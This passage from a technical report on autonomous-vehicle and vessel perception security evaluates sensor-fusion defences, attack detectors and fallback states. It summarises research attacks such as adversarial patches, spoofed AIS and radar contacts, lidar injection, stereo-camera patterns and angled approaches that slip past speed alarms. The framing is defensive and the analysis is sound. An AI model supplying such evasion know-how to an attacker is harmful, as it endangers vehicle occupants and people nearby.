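| Experiment | Sample | Detectors alone | With DFCR | Other defences |
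|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 300 scenes | 0.17 | 0.12 | None |
| Small changes across the picture | 100 scenes | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG compression 0.20; added noise 0.50 |
| Adversarial patches | Not stated | 0.25 | 0.00 | Adversarial training 0.20 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 100 examples | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
| Three false contacts | 100 examples | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| Five false contacts | 100 examples | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |

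In normal conditions, DFCR reduced the error by about 30 per cent, because real contacts confirmed one another and gained points. But every contact in this test was real, so adding 0.1 to each score would also have reduced the error. The test therefore did not measure how DFCR handles everyday false alarms.

DFCR also lowered the scores of some real contacts. The gap between score and truth was 0.77 larger for the worst contact than for the best, so at least one real contact must have scored 0.23 or less. The detectors alone report nothing below 0.3, so an operator who kept that threshold would have lost a contact that the original detector had found.

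In the second experiment, an evolutionary algorithm altered the picture until the AIS and radar detectors reported contacts that did not exist. DFCR reduced the error by 35 per cent, while JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, reduced it by 61 per cent. The false contacts had an average score of 0.69 without DFCR, 0.54 with it and 0.33 with compression.

Walter and colleagues fairly object that compression helps only against this kind of attack, that its results varied more, and that strong compression can erase a distant boat. But they did not measure how many real boats it erased, so the experiment does not show which defence is better overall, and a boat could use both.

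DFCR's design probably contributed to this weak result. The three sensors are physically separate, but their data pass through one picture, so someone who can alter that picture can attack two detectors at once. Reading the radar and AIS data directly, instead of from an image of their displays, would remove this shared weakness.

The patches attacked only the camera's detector and made it report objects that were not there. DFCR reduced the confidence of these false contacts from an average of 0.50 to zero every time. Retraining the detector with 197 attacked examples reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.20. Walter and colleagues attribute DFCR's success largely to the absence of matching radar or AIS contacts.

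They summarise their results as a reduction of "up to 100%" for both patches and spoofing. For spoofing, that figure applies only to a single false contact. The reduction was 20 per cent with three false contacts and 29 per cent with five. Their average score was 0.69 with three and 0.64 with five, high enough for an operator to take them seriously.

Walter and colleagues suggest that more contacts give DFCR more information to work with. That could explain the improvement between three and five contacts, but not why error rose from 0.00 to 0.51 between one and three. Perhaps some of the false contacts matched one another, so that a false AIS message and a false radar echo each gained points from the other. AIS has no built-in protection against false messages, and an attacker who can send one can probably send five. A designer should therefore plan around the weaker results.

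DFCR also takes longer to run than the detectors alone, averaging 0.28 seconds in the team's unoptimised program compared with 0.10. That is probably fast enough for a slow boat, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost 4 metres in that time. An attacker might also overload the system by filling the display with contacts. The team left this problem for later work.

### Boats without AIS and boats that disappear

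Large ships and passenger ships must carry AIS, but small craft need not. Suppose the camera detects a sea kayak with a confidence of 0.8. The kayak has no AIS, and its radar echo is too faint for the radar detector to report, so it has no matching contact and may fail all three checks. If it does, and each failure lowers its score by 0.3, the score falls to zero, as it would for a false object created by a patch.

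A developer can soften this rule. Walter and colleagues intend the software to expect a match only where one should exist, such as for an object large and close enough to show on radar. The developer could therefore exempt kayaks, but the exemption would also cover a false kayak that a patch made the camera report. The sensors provide the same evidence for the real kayak and the false one, so no choice of steps can tell them apart. The published results do not show how real boats without AIS scored.

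Every attack in the four experiments made DFCR report false objects, and none hid a real one, although hiding a boat is more likely to cause a collision. Walter and colleagues expect that comparing sensors could also help against attacks that hide objects, but their scoring rule may make these attacks worse. Suppose a boat carries no AIS, and a patch on its hull hides it from the camera but not from the radar. The radar contact then has no match, so it loses points, and the operator has less confidence in the radar even though it is right.

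This problem affects any rule that treats disagreement between sensors as a sign that a reported object is not real. To illustrate the trade-off with made-up figures, suppose each sensor misses 5 per cent of real objects, reports a false object in 2 per cent of empty scenes, and fails independently of the others.

| When the software accepts an object | Real objects missed | False objects accepted | Sensors to deceive to hide an object | Sensors to deceive to invent one |
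|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors report it | 9.75% | 0.04% | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.25% | 3.96% | 2 | 1 |
| At least two of three report it | 0.73% | 0.12% | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between acting on a detection from either one, which makes it easier to fake an object, and requiring both to agree, which makes it easier to hide a real object. A third sensor makes both attacks harder, but AIS is a poor third sensor because it only reports what other vessels transmit, and many small boats transmit nothing. A boat that relies on camera, radar and AIS therefore has at most two sensors that can detect a kayak without a transmitter.

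Designers can also use disagreement between sensors to trigger an alarm. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies a shore camera that watches for uncrewed attack boats approaching a port. Digital patches on the boats' hulls hid them in up to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker designed the patch on a related detector, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the target detector had a different design. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images. A boat hidden from the camera would still leave a radar track. The study assumes that software raises an alarm whenever a track has no camera match, whereas DFCR's rule would lower the boat's score for the same disagreement.

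### When the sensors agree and are wrong

Reifschneider tried 420 patch attacks meant to change the label a detector gives a boat, and none made it label a hostile boat as a harmless type. Physical disguise is simpler than a patch attack. Attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats and put dummies aboard uncrewed craft to make them look crewed. Camera and radar both correctly detect a boat in these cases, so an alarm for unmatched tracks won't reveal the disguise.

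Reifschneider therefore compared the camera's label with the boat's movement. The software raised an alarm if a boat labelled as a pleasure craft exceeded 21.9 knots or closed on the port at more than 10.9 knots. The closing-speed limit flagged 94 to 95 per cent of direct approaches at 15 and 20 knots that began within four nautical miles. The 21.9-knot limit flagged about 12 per cent, and most of those alarms would also have occurred without an attack.

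An attacker who knows the limits can steer at an angle to keep the closing speed down. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees away from the direct line to the port, closes at 20 × cos 60° = 10 knots, just below the limit. The checks flagged only 27 per cent of these approaches, but the detour takes about twice as long as a direct run, so people ashore have more time to notice the boat. A boat travelling at 30 knots and 70 degrees also closes slowly, but it exceeds the speed limit, and the checks caught 99 per cent of those boats. When the boat steered at 20 knots and 60 degrees and turned straight in for the last mile, the checks usually caught it, but the median warning was only half a minute.

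The two limits together also raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of ordinary approaches, and on 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure craft. A harbour that sees 200 pleasure craft a day could expect about 25 false alarms, which may be too many for one watchkeeper to investigate properly. Reifschneider used AIS tracks in place of radar and simulated the attacks, so the results are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting their performance in a real port.

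An autonomous vessel could make similar comparisons. If the camera labels a contact as a moored buoy but the radar shows it moving at 6 knots, either the label or the radar reading is wrong. This check would not catch every wrong label. A sailing yacht mislabelled as a motorboat would probably pass, because motorboats can also travel slowly.

The comparison works only if the label and the movement come from different sources. Reifschneider contrasts this approach with PercepGuard, an earlier defence for cars that takes both from the same camera, so an attack on the camera can corrupt both. Some systems for spotting suspicious ships have a similar weakness, because they take the ship's type and its movement from the same AIS messages.

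### Fusion as a target

Khan and colleagues argue that researchers wrongly assume sensor fusion is secure just because it adds redundancy. They found that only seven of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked systems that combine sensors. They attribute the shortage partly to the extra equipment, careful timing and expertise in several fields that such attacks require. The small number of published attacks therefore does not show that fusion is safe.

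How a system combines its sensors affects what an attacker can do. In late fusion, which DFCR uses, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the results. In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before detection, for example by attaching the colour and texture of each camera pixel to the lidar point in the same direction. Early fusion can use evidence too faint to interpret from either sensor alone. But the network blends the data before any separate check can compare the sensors, so a disagreement between them may not show in the output. Reifschneider cites research in which corrupting one sensor led a fused system to the wrong decision even though its other sensors were correct.

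Each type of sensor has its own weaknesses. An attacker can add false lidar points with a laser, but the timing must be precise. Lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so an error of 3 nanoseconds moves a point by about half a metre. Electromagnetic interference can also distort lidar data, and some attacks slow the processing of the data instead of changing it. False radio signals can change the speed that a radar measures, so that a car ahead appears to brake. Objects wrapped in metal foil can mislead radar without a transmitter. Sound waves can blur a camera's image.

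Attackers can also exploit the way sensors complement one another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes the frustum attack of 2022, which used false lidar points to deceive all eight perception algorithms tested, including ones that combined lidar with a camera. A camera measures direction much better than distance. If a real car is 30 metres ahead, the camera image will also seem to match false lidar points 10 metres ahead in the same direction. A low camera on a boat has the same limitation.

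A single object can also deceive several sensors. According to the survey, researchers in 2021 made 3D-printed objects that evaded every camera-and-lidar system they tested, and by 2024 another team had used one object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. The object's shape affects all three, so the attacker does not need to synchronise any transmitters.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether matching false camera and lidar data could make a system accept a nonexistent object. They added images of cars and pedestrians to recorded street scenes and put matching clusters of lidar points in the same places. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5 per cent), including 88 per cent of the cars and 83 per cent of the pedestrians.

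These figures are less alarming than they look. The researchers inserted data closely resembling what a real car or pedestrian would produce, and a detector that rejected such data would also miss real people. They also only simulated the hardest part of the attack. On a road, the attacker would have to know how the car's camera and lidar were aligned, then project an image and inject lidar points at the same moment while the car moved. The earlier review by Khan and colleagues suggests that the two signals would have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. Many car cameras also have filters that block most infrared light, which makes an invisible projection harder.

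It is also unclear how much the camera mattered. The target system used PointPillars, a detector originally designed for lidar points alone, and Khan and Hasan do not report how often the false lidar points would have succeeded without the images. The experiment does support the more limited conclusion that comparing sensors will not expose a false object if an attacker can make every sensor report it.

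### Two cameras that make the same mistake

A stereo camera is a particularly clear case of redundancy without independence. It has two lenses side by side, and software finds the same point in both images. The farther away the point is, the less it shifts between them:

distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses ÷ shift

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, the distance to an object in metres is 84 divided by its shift in pixels between the two images. The back of a van 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels. If the van carries stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 10 or 4 pixels instead, even though both images are accurate. The van would appear to be 8.4 metres away with a shift of 10 pixels and 21 metres away with a shift of 4.

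Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. The neural networks had a similar weakness, so replacing the older algorithms with AI would not solve the problem.

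In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels less than 6 metres in half a second. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the system judge part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and did not need to cover the whole scene.

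*DoubleStar* (2021) had already shown that stereo cameras can match the wrong features. Projected lights created false nearby obstacles because the software treated two different light sources as the same object. However, simply repeating a pattern does not always fool the cameras. In one test in *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch of this kind left the distance estimate almost unchanged, at 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so the pattern's size in pixels may explain part of the difference.

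Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error by accident, so carmakers have a reason to fix the weakness even if nobody ever attacks, and it is easier to find in ordinary test drives. Existing defences failed in tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who propose using the similarity scores that the matching software already calculates. When several matches score about equally well, the software can detect that the distance is ambiguous and suppress the false match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeating patterns, instead of only training them on more examples.

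Lidar could provide a useful check here, because stripes do not change the time a laser pulse takes to return. But the software must keep the two distances separate long enough to compare them, and the designers must decide which one should control the brakes.

### When redundancy helps

Extra sensors reduce risk only to the extent that they fail independently, and only if the design specifies what happens when they disagree. Even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit. In the earlier example, two sensors that each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 failed together about once in a million encounters, because their failures were independent. If one failure in ten had a cause that affected both sensors, they would fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, or 100 times as often.

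Counting sensors is a poor way to judge a design. During design, the engineer responsible for perception should list what each comparison between sensors depends on and look for anything that could corrupt both readings.

| Comparison | What could corrupt both sides | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right images of a stereo camera | A repeating pattern | Distance from lidar or radar |
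| Camera label and movement measured by the same camera | An adversarial patch | Movement measured by radar |
| Ship type and movement from AIS | False AIS messages | A radar track |
| Radar and AIS contacts read from one picture | Changes to that picture | Data taken directly from each receiver |
| Camera direction and lidar distance | False lidar points in line with a real object | Distance from radar |

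These checks can fail too, since an attacker may also deceive the radar. But that requires a different method, and ideally different equipment.

The right response to a disagreement between sensors depends on the vehicle. For a slow survey boat in open water, stopping whenever either the camera or the radar reports an object usually does little harm, so the designer can accept more false alarms to avoid missing a kayak. A truck on a motorway cannot brake hard for every unconfirmed object without endangering the traffic behind it, but it might slow down gently while another sensor checks. DFCR leaves the decision to an operator, which is reasonable while someone is watching. When the link to the operator fails, a low score has no effect unless the software acts on it.

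Before each release, testers should attack every sensor alone and in combination. Three sensors give seven combinations: each one alone, each pair, and all three together. In each, the attacker may try to invent an object or hide one, which makes 14 cases. The Plymouth experiments covered some of the seven cases of inventing an object and none of the cases of hiding one. If the head of testing cannot run all 14, testers should start with the attacks that hide an object, using small boats without AIS. The test record should include the result of each check, because the final score can be 1.0 even when a check has failed.

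## Detecting attacks while driving and falling back to a safe state

Testing will miss some attacks, so a vehicle also has to look for signs of attack while it drives, which engineers call runtime monitoring. Monitoring protects people only if the vehicle can respond to an alarm by doing something safer than driving on, and if false alarms do less harm than the attacks would. Researchers have made more progress on detecting attacks than on responding to them.

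### Three attacks on a simulated car's cameras

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built *AD²*, a detector for attacks on a car's cameras. They first measured how such attacks affect a complete driving system. In the CARLA simulator, they tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. Both agents combine cameras with other sensors, but the attacks altered only the camera images.

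One attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another imitated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image. A third made faint changes to the digital image so that a detector would report objects that do not exist.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100.

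| Attack on Transfuser | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| False objects, fainter changes | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| False objects, stronger changes | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Severe interference | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Attacking every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, still reduced its score to 60 or less.

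Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands, and it usually performed better under attack. But even without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time and scored only 74. Continuous blur reduced its score to 1.5.

The scores appear to come from one run per setting, which may explain why interference on every fourth frame did no damage while interference on every eleventh frame did a lot. The tests show that these attacks can ruin a drive, but there are too few runs to rank them.

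### How AD² recognises an attack

AD² examines the left, centre and right camera images from the current moment and from a twentieth of a second earlier. A small neural network reduces each image to 64 numbers. A second component compares the overlapping views from the three cameras, and a third compares the two moments. The detector then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It does not need access to the driving model's internals, so a manufacturer could add it to software bought from a supplier.

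Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every sample correctly, including all 1,780 normal ones. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. An onboard computer may be slower, but it would have 50 milliseconds between frames. An earlier detector, CyberDet, was 98.1 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the normal samples.

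The perfect score covers only the three attacks that AD² had learned to recognise, so a carmaker has no evidence yet that it would notice a fourth kind. Sahu and colleagues also tried methods that learn what normal images look like and flag anything unusual. These methods recognised blur but could not reliably tell the other two attacks from normal images, and their overall accuracy was about 40 per cent.

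### Signs of attack outside the image

An attack may also affect how the car steers or how hard its computer works. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) measured these effects on small camera-guided cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. The team ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run.

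| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | +2% | Almost none |
| False lane lines projected on the track | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Similar method with ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

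These patterns could help a car choose its response. If the steering is wrong but the computer is working normally, someone may be altering commands after they leave the model. The car could then limit how sharply it turns. If the frame rate drops sharply, the car could discard old images and slow down. Nguyen and colleagues proposed such responses but did not test any detector or defence.

The huge processing load from the ten-step method is of limited use for detecting attacks, because it arose from the researchers computing the attack on the car's own computer, which slowed everything else. An attacker who prints a patch at home puts no extra load on the car. The projected lane lines caused no slowdown either, because the model was processing an ordinary image of what seemed to be a road.

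Abnormal steering is also harder to recognize on a public road. The team compared each attacked run with average steering on the same track, but a car in a city has no such baseline, and roadworks can make it swerve even when there is no attack. Monitoring the computer is therefore better at detecting an intruder in the software than at detecting a deceptive object beside the road.

### False alarms across a fleet

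Waymo's robotaxis drive 50 million autonomous miles each quarter, or roughly 4 million a week, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If an attack detector on that fleet raised one false alarm per 10,000 miles, it would cause about 400 needless interventions a week.

If each alarm took a remote operator ten minutes, they would take about 67 hours in total, or less than two full-time jobs. Cars braking or stopping in traffic for no reason would be a bigger problem. The alarms might also cluster, for example when low sun dazzles the cameras of every car on the same street.

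The tests of AD² are far too small to show that it could achieve even this rate. One false alarm per 10,000 miles, at an average of 20 mph and 20 frames a second, means one in 36 million frames. With no false alarms in 1,780 samples, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.17 per cent. A rate just below that would produce about 120 false alarms an hour at that frame rate.

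A large fleet can quickly measure how often the detector raises false alarms by running it without letting it control the cars. About 30,000 miles without a false alarm would show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in about an hour and a quarter. Measuring how often the detector misses attacks requires staging them on a test track, because real attacks are too rare.

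Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, show the effect of moving that threshold. They blinded a scale-model car's depth camera with a laser and trained a detector to recognise the resulting behaviour. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of normal samples. Raising the threshold to 0.4 reduced this to 4 per cent, and the detector still caught every attack sample. At 0.6, it missed 26 of the 13,902 attack samples.

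Those figures come from only a fifth of the data and are probably too favourable. Across the whole dataset, the same type of model missed about 11 per cent of attack samples.

The trade-off is easier to judge in fleet terms. The following figures are invented, and assume that attackers target two cars a week.

| Threshold | False alarms per 10,000 miles | Needless interventions a week | Attacks missed | Attacks missed a year |
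|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 4,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 400 | 5% | 5 |
| High | 0.1 | 40 | 20% | 21 |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one would catch about four more attacks a year but cause about 187,000 more needless interventions. That many gentle slowdowns might be acceptable, but not that many stops, so a designer can use a low threshold for slowing down and a high one for stopping.

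Another way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after three alarms in a row, but an attack on every eleventh frame would then never trigger a response. Requiring any three alarms within two seconds would catch it, because at least three of the 40 frames in that time would show the attack. However, this rule would also produce more false alarms. Forty frames contain 9,880 possible sets of three, but only 38 sets of three in a row, so rare, independent errors would trigger this rule about 260 times as often as the three-in-a-row rule.

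### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Slowing down is the mildest response and gives the car more time to correct a mistake. In *AdROD*, a simulated car approached a stop sign with adversarial patches on it. How often the undefended car failed to stop properly depended mainly on its speed, not on how many images it processed per second.

The vehicle can also switch to a simpler backup controller. Sahu and colleagues suggest one with actions worked out in advance, such as parking safely, but leave it to future work. Tsai and colleagues tested a backup against a different kind of attack, in which they tampered with the settings of their model car's object detector while the car was driving. The car regularly compared hashes of the detector's model and settings with trusted values. When the hashes differed, it switched to a verified backup and restored the original files. In one run, it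 kept driving and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

The team reports that detection took 0.03 seconds, but that was probably because a check happened to be due. Checks ran every one, three or five seconds. With a five-second interval, a full-sized car at 50 km/h could travel almost 70 metres before a check detected the tampering.

To protect against an adversarial patch, a detector's backup has to work differently from the detector, for example by using radar to keep a safe distance. The patch would also fool a second copy of the same detector, and checking the files would not reveal the attack.

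*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares definitions in which a person, the driving software or a separate system stops the vehicle. A separate system is preferable after an attack, because the attacker may have deceived the driving software.

A remote operator can use judgement that the car lacks, but may be looking at the same corrupted images. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that the stationary car's sensors are the operator's main source of information. They also expect mistakes when operators who have had little to do must suddenly understand an unfamiliar situation, perhaps while watching several cars. The alarm should therefore show which sensor is suspect and display data from the others.

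### Stopping a car and stopping a boat

If nothing else is trustworthy, the vehicle has to enter a safe state. Car regulations call this a "minimal risk condition", which means only the least risky option available. Kröger and Brettin stress that it may still be unacceptably dangerous. A car stopped in a motorway lane is one example.

Moving the damaged car to the hard shoulder is usually safer than leaving it where it stopped, but the operator's connection could fail halfway, the car could swerve, or its movement could surprise other drivers. European rules require the car's self-checks or an operator to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone before the car drives on. This is hard to confirm after an attack, because an attacker with a transmitter can switch it off and then on again.

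A stopped car can also endanger people outside the traffic around it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. The reports do not attribute either case to an attack, but a false alarm from an attack detector could have the same result. People already exploit robotaxis' tendency to stop, and an attacker could do so by setting off the detector.

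A boat usually has more time than a car. A car that stops in its lane may have another car two seconds behind it. A boat that shuts down its engine in a 2-knot current takes half an hour to drift one nautical mile, which may be harmless in open water. In a narrow channel, the same drift would run it aground on a bank 100 metres away in about a minute and a half.

Loitering under power avoids drifting, but it requires an accurate position. If an attacker is spoofing the boat's satellite signal, the boat may correct for a false position and move towards danger. Drifting does not depend on any sensor. The choice should therefore depend on what the alarm concerns. A boat can loiter if its camera is suspect, but if its position is suspect, it may be safer drifting or, in shallow water, at anchor.

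The boat still has duties to other vessels under either option. Under the collision regulations, a boat with its engine stopped is still under way unless it is anchored, moored or aground, and may still have to keep clear of others. It needs a working lookout and an engine ready to start.

The designer should write down the response for each type of alarm and each operating area. The head of testing should then trigger the alarms on a real vehicle and record where it stops.

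### Attackers who know about the detector

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that attackers did not know about AD². They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. This is plausible for the blur and interference attacks, but background noise offers no protection against someone who alters the digital images directly.

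Adaptive attackers have defeated many earlier detectors, including ten published methods that one team bypassed. *SpaNN* (2025) describes an adaptive attack on detectors of adversarial patches. The researchers designed the attack against one detector, but two others, Jedi and Themis, performed far worse under it than their developers had reported.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a defence called PAD largely withstood adaptive attacks. However, it took about 30 seconds per image and tended to mistake people for patches in physical tests, either of which makes it unacceptable in a car.

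There is better news from Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Their method compares a model that draws boxes around objects with one that outlines their shapes. Let *a* be the share of the first model's objects that match the second's in place and label, and *b* the share of the second's that match the first's. The consistency score is:

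C = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

If the models find ten and eight objects, and six match, then *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.75 and C is about 0.67. C averaged 0.91 on normal images and 0.10 when only the first model was attacked. It averaged 0.52 under an adaptive attack that made both models err in similar ways. Even against the hardest adaptive attacks, a normal image scored higher than an attacked one about 95 per cent of the time.

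This resistance is real, but it barely weakened the attack. The first model's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 29.8 to 1.2 under the adaptive attack and to 0.04 under the ordinary one, so the model was almost useless either way. The 95 per cent figure also does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a threshold strict enough for a large fleet.

Defenders reply that a vehicle can combine several checks, including comparisons between sensors. Combining checks, like adding sensors, helps less if one attack method can defeat them all.

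Layers help most when evading one of them weakens the attack. When *SpaNN* made its attack stealthier, the attack's effect on the model declined faster than the detector's ability to find it. The benchmark found something similar for Jedi, which looks for the disorderly pixels that many patches need to work. A patch can evade detection but do less harm, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about Jedi.

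Some attacks leave each sensor reading looking normal, so checking readings individually would not reveal them. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes one that slightly delays some sensor data, so that the software combines observations from different moments. To detect it, the dissertation proposes comparing how the sensors' data change over time.

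Making attacks harder helps less if one successful attack works on a whole fleet. Tsai and colleagues suggest periodically changing software settings and communication channels, which could force the attacker to start again. In the benchmark, defences with random elements were also harder to beat. But each variation needs testing, and failures are harder to investigate when the detector behaves differently from car to car.

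A detector is therefore worth having against known attacks and careless attackers, but the vehicle's safety should not depend on it. Limits on speed and steering should apply even when there is no alarm.

### Logs for recognising an attack afterwards

If the detector misses an attack, an investigator may be the first person to notice it, and a log that contains only alarms would be useless to them. Nguyen and colleagues recorded model outputs, steering commands and processing times for every frame, which is a good starting point, but a vehicle in service needs to record more.

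| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| When each sensor took a reading and when the computer received it | Delayed or replayed data |
| Each sensor's detections and confidence scores before fusion | An object that one sensor missed or invented |
| The attack detector's score for every frame, and its threshold | An attack that stayed just below the threshold |
| The planned path, the commands sent and the actual movement | Commands altered after planning |
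| Processing time, frame rate and memory use | An intruder's program or an overloaded computer |
| Software version and hashes of models and settings | Tampered files |
| Changes of controller, operator commands and loss of connection | Harm caused by the response to an alarm |
| Original sensor data around unusual events | The patch, projection or false signal itself |

A boat should also keep the AIS messages it receives and its radar data, since an investigator may need to compare them.

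Storing all the original sensor data is impractical. Continuous summary records of 1 kilobyte per frame, at 20 frames a second, take about 52 gigabytes over 30 days, while uncompressed video from three 2-megapixel cameras would fill the same space in less than two and a half minutes. The vehicle can hold the latest minute of original data in temporary memory and save it after an alarm, a collision, hard braking, an operator's intervention or a disagreement between sensors. It should also save some ordinary moments at random, because a missed attack may not cause any of these events.

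An intruder who controls the onboard computer could alter the log, so the vehicle should sign its records and send copies off the vehicle whenever it has a connection. The security engineer can test the logging by staging an attack on a track and giving the logs to an investigator who does not know what happened. If the investigator cannot identify the attack, the engineer should find out which record was missing and add it before the next release.

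## Interference with robotaxis and ships in service

The interference that robotaxis and ships have met in service is much cruder than a backdoor or an adversarial patch, and includes methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. In Denver, a man has repeatedly trapped driverless cars with traffic cones. At sea, false satellite signals have made ships appear many kilometres from where they are.

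### Traffic cones in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. Since then, a man the police have not identified has repeatedly stopped a Toyota in front of the company's cars, placed orange cones around them so they could not leave, and thrown eggs at them. The Toyota is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, but nobody has established the man's motive.

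Waymo counts at least 30 incidents, and one of its investigators reported seven of them to the police, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). San Vicente's *Un mystérieux conducteur de Lyft harcèle les robotaxis Waymo* (2026) also attributes the figure of 30 to Waymo, but Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* attributes it to the police report. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) mentions seven incidents in October alone. These figures are compatible, but they probably all come from Waymo, so they aren't independent evidence.

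Waymo took the cars out of service to clean them. The cleaning cost about $2,000 for 30 incidents, or about $67 each, not counting lost fares.

The Denver district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. It is still collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for another legal way to stop the man. In San Francisco, prosecutors charged a man in 2025 with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage, over incidents involving Waymo cars (San Francisco District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). An operator therefore cannot count on criminal law to deter someone who delays a car without damaging it.

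The man in Denver exploited a sensible rule in the planning software and used his own car to block the way ahead. Tangermann explains that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking an area they must not enter. The cones were real, so the man did not have to fool a model, and a detector that labelled every cone correctly would have left the Waymo just as stuck. Adversarial training would not have helped, and neither would comparing sensors, since camera and lidar would have agreed that there were cones on the road.

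### The San Francisco protests of 2023

Three years earlier, protesters in San Francisco had already stopped robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposed the spread of driverless cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that flashed its lights and then stayed where it was. The group did this dozens of times over a few months, and stopped about ten cars on its most successful night in one week of July, according to Mission Local (2023).

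It is less clear why a cone on the bonnet works. The protesters believed the cars treated it as a sign of an emergency. Waymo said the protesters had misunderstood how its cars operate, but neither company told KQED the real reason. The cone may have blocked a sensor's view.

The cars stayed stuck until a technician came to reset them, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023). The protesters told Mission Local that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at a time, which would provide 48,000 minutes of service in an eight-hour evening. If ten cars each lost ten minutes, the company would lose 100 minutes, or about 0.2 per cent.

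The effect on a particular street can be much larger. KSL TV quotes a post in which the group jokingly credited Cruise with trapping human drivers, after two of the company's cars stalled at opposite ends of a block. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of self-driving cars obstructing rescue work. KQED does not link those incidents to cones, but a blockade at the wrong moment could also obstruct rescuers. Blockades can also affect passengers. The protesters tried to choose empty cars, but once they could not see through the dark windows and approached a car with a woman inside.

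### Why cars cannot simply ignore cones

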